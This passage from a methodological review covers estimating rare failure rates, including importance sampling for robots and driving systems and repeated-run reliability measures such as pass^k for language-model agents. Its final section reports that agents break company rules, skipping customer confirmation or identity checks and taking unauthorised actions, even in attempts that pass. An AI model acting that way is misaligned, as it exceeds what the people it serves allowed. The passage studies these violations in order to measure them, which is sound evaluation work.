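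The predictor also helped to choose between checkpoints. Among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 never failed in plain testing, so that test couldn't rank them. The version chosen with the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability didn't improve steadily during training.

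### Robots and cars in 2025 and 2026

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to episodes in which the evaluator can intervene at every step, in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They trained a failure predictor for several robots and used it both to collect training data and to test the resulting policies. For Go2, a simulated four-legged robot, the predictor helped choose the next bump or hollow in the ground from 10,000 candidates.

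The estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000 episodes for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved one. Each estimate used about 120,000 episodes. In that many episodes without guidance, the original policy would have failed about 43 times and the improved one about 18 times. The guided test had 681 episodes in which only the original policy failed and 335 in which only the improved one did.

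When the evaluator intervenes at every step, the weight of an episode is the product of one ratio per step. If Q makes each of 30 bumps twice as likely as P does, the weight is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. So even a modest bias at each step can make the weights extremely uneven. He and colleagues mixed in some uniformly chosen terrain and returned to fully uniform sampling when the accumulated weight passed a limit. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) instead lets Q depend on the current state of the system. On four tasks with many steps, this gave more accurate estimates than plain testing or existing forms of importance sampling.

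He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on the task of putting a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (1.3% to 6.6%). They computed these intervals with the bootstrap, which can't account for a failure that never occurred in the trials, however large its weight would have been.

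They report an "effective sample size" of 12.44 for the 50 trials, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This measures how uneven the weights are, which doesn't determine how precise the estimated failure rate is. For example, the walking robot's 200 episodes have an effective sample size of about 100 by the same formula, but they estimate the rate of falls on wet floors as precisely as 105,000 plain episodes would.

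Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also apply the method to complete driving systems in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They use a simulated town where the other cars normally behave like human drivers. At each moment, the program calculates which car is most likely to cause a crash, given how likely each of its possible manoeuvres is, and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The remaining cars drive normally, so their ratios are 1 and the weights stay more manageable.

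Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this simulation to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. In a separate test, the system hit a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Like the truck's hit rates, this figure describes only the tested cases, which the researchers deliberately weighted toward risky ones.

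The tested system crashed about once in 330 miles, so plain simulation would also have found crashes quickly. The method is more valuable for a system as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 333,000 miles. But its efficiency then depends on an assumption like that of Uesato and colleagues, because the program uses a model of a human driver in place of the system under test to calculate which manoeuvres are dangerous. If the system fails where a human wouldn't, the program may select the wrong manoeuvres to test.

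Subset simulation doesn't need a failure predictor because it divides a rare event into more common steps. Suppose 10% of trips bring two cars within five metres of each other, 10% of those bring them within two metres, 10% of those within half a metre, and 10% of those end in a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, and the evaluator can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred trips. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, reports that practitioners already use such techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables. The method also needs a score that measures how close a trip came to failure, such as the distance between cars. Uesato and colleagues didn't use it because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed.

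### Estimating the tail from logged data

Some policies, such as those that choose medical treatments, can't be run safely before deployment, so the evaluator may have only a log of earlier decisions by doctors or another policy. Importance sampling can reweight each logged episode by P/Q, where P is the probability of its actions under the new policy and Q is their probability under the old one. But if the old policy never took some action, the log contains no evidence about that action's results. A log from careful experts therefore contains the least evidence about the reckless actions that could cause the new policy's worst episodes.

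In *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Da, Jenkins and colleagues (2023) ranked policies by how closely their actions matched an expert's in logged situations. To check the worst-case ranking, they ran each policy for 10,000 episodes on simple control tasks and averaged the lowest 5% of returns (the CVaR at 5%). When policies had similar mean returns, their method ranked them by worst-case performance more accurately than the existing methods they tested.

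The method doesn't estimate returns, though. A policy could agree with the expert on 999 of 1,000 decisions and cause a disaster with the remaining one. Da and colleagues mention other methods that estimate or bound the whole distribution of returns from a log, but these need either the old policy's action probabilities or frequent rewards.

### Are the failures realistic?

The truck study gives some support to engineers who object that a search produces failures that would never happen in practice. Under the study's noise model, adaptive stress testing chose errors that were far less likely than those from the diffusion method. Even with the diffusion method, the researchers classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can. The maze search by Ruderman and colleagues likewise found layouts that the usual generator almost never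 produces.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares generated failures with the true distribution of failures, scoring how closely they match the common kinds and how much of the full variety they cover. But this comparison needs a sample of real failures from plain simulation, which the evaluator lacks when failures are very rare.

Much of the objection doesn't apply to a failure rate estimated with importance sampling. A one-in-a-billion situation adds almost nothing to the rate, however often the evaluator tests it, because its weight is so small. Uesato and colleagues also drew all their tracks and poses from the ordinary test distribution, so every failure they found could have occurred in a plain test.

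But these probabilities are only as accurate as P, which is itself a guess. The truck's noise model treats successive errors as independent, so it assigns a probability below one in 10¹⁶ to ten errors in a row that are each more than two standard deviations in the same direction. A real sensor might be knocked out of alignment and make the same error all day. Warner and colleagues argue that their noise model is an upper limit, so a sensor that meets it should be at least as safe as their simulations. Their argument accounts for the size of the errors but doesn't address how long they last.

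Evaluators can compare P with real data. Liu and colleagues adjusted the frequency of human errors in their simulation until the mix of crashes resembled real crash records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic, though the agreement comes partly from the adjustment. It doesn't show how people would behave around a driverless car. Autoware also received the exact positions of other road users, so its crash rate leaves out perception failures.

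Random testing depends on P just as much. If a simulator's designers never include wet floors, a robot that slips on them will still appear safe after a million random episodes. When a search finds a failure that is unlikely under P, it may therefore be worth checking the simulator's assumptions before dismissing it.

Evaluators can also make their results less dependent on P by reporting the two parts of the estimate separately. For the walking robot, they would report ten falls in 100 episodes on wet floors, and an assumption that 0.1% of floors are wet. A hospital where 2% of floors are wet could then calculate, without another test, that the robot would fall on a wet floor in about one of every 500 episodes.

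## Repeated runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as searching a database, writing to a customer or issuing a refund. The model doesn't learn during the test, so the agent is a fixed policy. Each attempt at a task is a test episode, and most tests record only whether it passed or failed.

When each attempt is scored only as a success or failure, the average return is the success rate, and CVaR over attempts adds no information. To assess worst-case performance, an evaluator has to repeat each task to find those the agent solves only sometimes, and look separately for rare harmful actions.

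### pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a document of company rules and tools for reading and changing the records. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

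The simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. If attempts are independent and the agent solves task i with probability $p_i$, then for M tasks

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,k}.$$

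Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where a program can test every answer and keep one that works, but a customer using an agent usually gets only one attempt.

Suppose a selective agent always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent solves every task 60% of the time:

| Measure | Selective agent | Erratic agent |
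|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass^8 | 0.60 | 0.6⁸ = 0.017 |
| pass@8 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4⁸ = 0.999 |
| Success rate on the worst quarter of tasks | 0 | 0.60 |

The selective agent scores far higher than the erratic agent on pass^8 but far lower on its worst quarter of tasks. A company can find the selective agent's failures by testing and send those requests to its staff, which it can't do for the erratic agent. But a customer whose request the selective agent can't solve will never get help from it, however often they try. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, so a high pass^k doesn't rule out a group of tasks that the agent always fails.

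To estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes, Yao and colleagues use the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if an agent passes four of five attempts, four of the ten possible sets of three attempts contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate gives 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. This method overestimates pass^3 on average because it can count the same successful attempt more than once. The unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k attempts per task.

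GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, had a success rate of 61% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 (the average chance of solving a task in all eight runs) was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The figures would fit an agent that always solves 23% of the tasks and solves each of the others half the time. Such an agent would have a success rate of 61.5% and a pass^8 of 23.3%.

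The difference between pass@k and pass^k can be just as large in research tasks. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 three attempts at each of five problems from published machine-learning papers. The agent improved on the baseline methods in one of the 15 attempts, and that attempt also beat the original paper's solution. If success means improving on the baselines, the estimated pass@3 is 0.2 and the estimated pass^3 is 0. Because there was only one success, the 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from 0.2% to 32%.

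### Consistency in 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Every model attempted each task five times.

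To measure how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task, they give each task a score of $(2s - 1)^2$, where s is the share of attempts at that task that succeeded. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation.) With five attempts, a task can get one of three scores:

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency |
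|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, but the resulting score is hard to interpret without the success rate. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its true consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. A faulty task that no agent can pass also raises the consistency score.

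Measuring consistency over only five attempts also overstates it. The erratic agent's true consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, but its average measured score would be 0.23, because chance sometimes produces four or five equal results. For five attempts, replacing the measured score C with (5C − 1)/4 removes this bias. The bias is largest for the least consistent agents, so it understates the differences between models. It doesn't change the models' expected order, since they all had the same number of attempts.

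Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because small rounding differences depend on what else the server is computing. The researchers warn that their results may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform well.

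Rabanser and colleagues also combined several measures into an overall reliability score. They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. A public dashboard has the results for each model.

The overall score is the average of three parts:

- **Consistency** covers outcomes, the agent's sequence of actions, and its use of resources such as time and money.
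- **Predictability** measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness** covers tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded requests.

Outcome consistency is a third of the first part, so it makes up a ninth of the total score. Tool failures and data formats make up another two-ninths, and most models already scored close to the maximum on both. This left the overall score less room to rise, which may explain part of the "small improvements". The low outcome consistency is more direct evidence than the overall score that agents often fail tasks they can solve.

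The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks. If the tasks' consistency scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a model's average has a standard error of about 0.08, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

### The worst case beside the mean

Some tests give each attempt a score between 0 and 1, so evaluators can use the same tail statistics as for returns. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean, the worst score, CVaR at 20% and the share of attempts that score at least 0.9. The agents had to collect trade records from a simulated online service that returns errors and duplicates, then submit a clean list.

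They first had to repair the benchmark. The original scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) retried failed requests and removed duplicates itself, so a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for two leading models. The scoring program also gave an invented list of records the same score as the correct one. In the repaired version, the model has to handle errors and duplicates, and its score depends on how many records are missing or wrong.

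Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks with ten environment seeds, or 50 attempts per model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest mean (0.974) and never scored below 0.824. Two other models had almost the same mean as each other:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Worst of 50 attempts | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| CVaR at 20% (worst ten attempts) | 0.720 | 0.799 |
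| Share scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

GPT-5 had the study's largest gap between mean and worst score, at 0.930. Its worst score and CVaR were lower than Claude Haiku's, but 36 of its attempts reached the 0.9 threshold, compared with 30 of Claude Haiku's. Which model looks more reliable depends on whether the user worries more about complete failures or slightly imperfect lists.

There is little evidence about complete failures, meaning attempts that score zero. GPT-5's worst ten attempts average 0.720, so their total is 2.8 points short of a perfect 10. Three zeros would make it at least 3 points short, so at most two of the 50 attempts can have failed completely. If one of those zeros had been 0.8, GPT-5's CVaR would have been 0.80, the same as Claude Haiku's. Even if Claude Haiku fails completely once in 50 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of having no complete failures in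 50 attempts.

More repeats can also help explain why an agent fails. GPT-4o got every record right in some attempts at the duplicates task and none in others. In a follow-up, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts. The 47% average would not have pointed to the error, which was a page number off by one in a request. GPT-4o changed that request in all 14 successes and in none of the 16 failures.

The choice of scaffold can affect an agent's success rate as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 τ-bench tasks with each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold altered one model's success rate by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks. With one attempt per task, the differences weren't statistically significant, but they were large enough that a report should name the scaffold.

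### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

An evaluator who can afford 400 attempts could run 400 tasks once each or 20 tasks 20 times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average success rate for M randomly chosen tasks with N attempts each:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{MN}.$$

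Here p is the agent's true success probability on a task and $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variance of p across tasks. This is the earlier formula for training runs and episodes, with tasks in place of training runs.

In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts per task, Milletarì and Kundu got an average success rate of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as independent would have given a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

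They leave the division of a budget to future work, but their formulas are enough to compare the options. In their example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. With 400 attempts, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Success rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | No unbiased estimate |
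| 50 | 8 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.146 | 0.111 |

Running as many different tasks as possible, once each, is the best way to estimate the success rate. But one attempt per task can't distinguish the selective agent from the erratic one. The best of these options for estimating pass^8 is 50 tasks with eight attempts each, because an unbiased estimate requires at least eight attempts per task.

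These comparisons assume that new tasks cost nothing. If writing and checking a task costs as much as $c$ attempts, the earlier rule for costly training runs gives $\sqrt{2c}$ attempts per task for the success rate in this example, or ten attempts when $c = 50$.

If the evaluator only cares about the tasks in the benchmark, for example because the agent will do no others, the first term disappears. More repeats can then make the average as precise as the evaluator likes, although they don't make the benchmark more representative of other tasks.

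Repeated runs also help show whether an update has made a model worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on 507 business tasks in five areas. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in every area, but its observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, about a quarter of them. Some of these falls are probably due to chance, since only 164 of the 417 changes in either direction were individually significant. A company that relies on a few of these tasks should run them repeatedly on the new version before installing it.

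### Counting harmful actions

An attempt can pass and still include a harmful action. τ-bench checks the final database, so an agent can pass by issuing the right refund even if it broke the company's rules by not asking the customer to confirm it first. Evaluators need to check the record of each attempt for such actions.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. They gave each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and computed a safety score:

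$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

They left the safety score out of the overall reliability score because violations are rare and an average would hide them. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted part of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025.

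However, the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of attempts also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Even when reported separately, the score doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from more frequent minor violations, so a report should also give the number of violations at each level of severity. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and severe ones were rare, but a language model judged the attempts and may have missed some violations or reported false ones.

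The number of different tasks limits what a test without violations can show, as with the robot tested on 20 objects. If an agent completes 26 tasks five times each without a violation, it could still cause harm on up to 11% of similar tasks (at 95% confidence).

When violations occur, the appropriate confidence interval for their rate depends on which attempts the testers pooled. Suppose they find an unauthorised action in 10 of 122 attempts, or 8%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard approximation for proportions, is 4.5% to 14%. This is a reasonable estimate if all the attempts involve one agent and each uses a different, randomly chosen task.

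Suppose the 122 attempts come from several models, and one model made 22 of them and took all ten unauthorised actions. Its rate is 45%, while the other models took none in their 100 attempts. The range of 4.5% to 14% includes neither rate, and the overall 8% depends on how often the testers ran that one model.

Mixing tasks causes the same problem. If all ten unauthorised actions happened on one task that the testers repeated many times, the result is strong evidence about that task but weak evidence about how many other tasks would lead to such actions. An interval for a mixed set of attempts is therefore only a rough guide, and testers should also publish the counts for each model and task.
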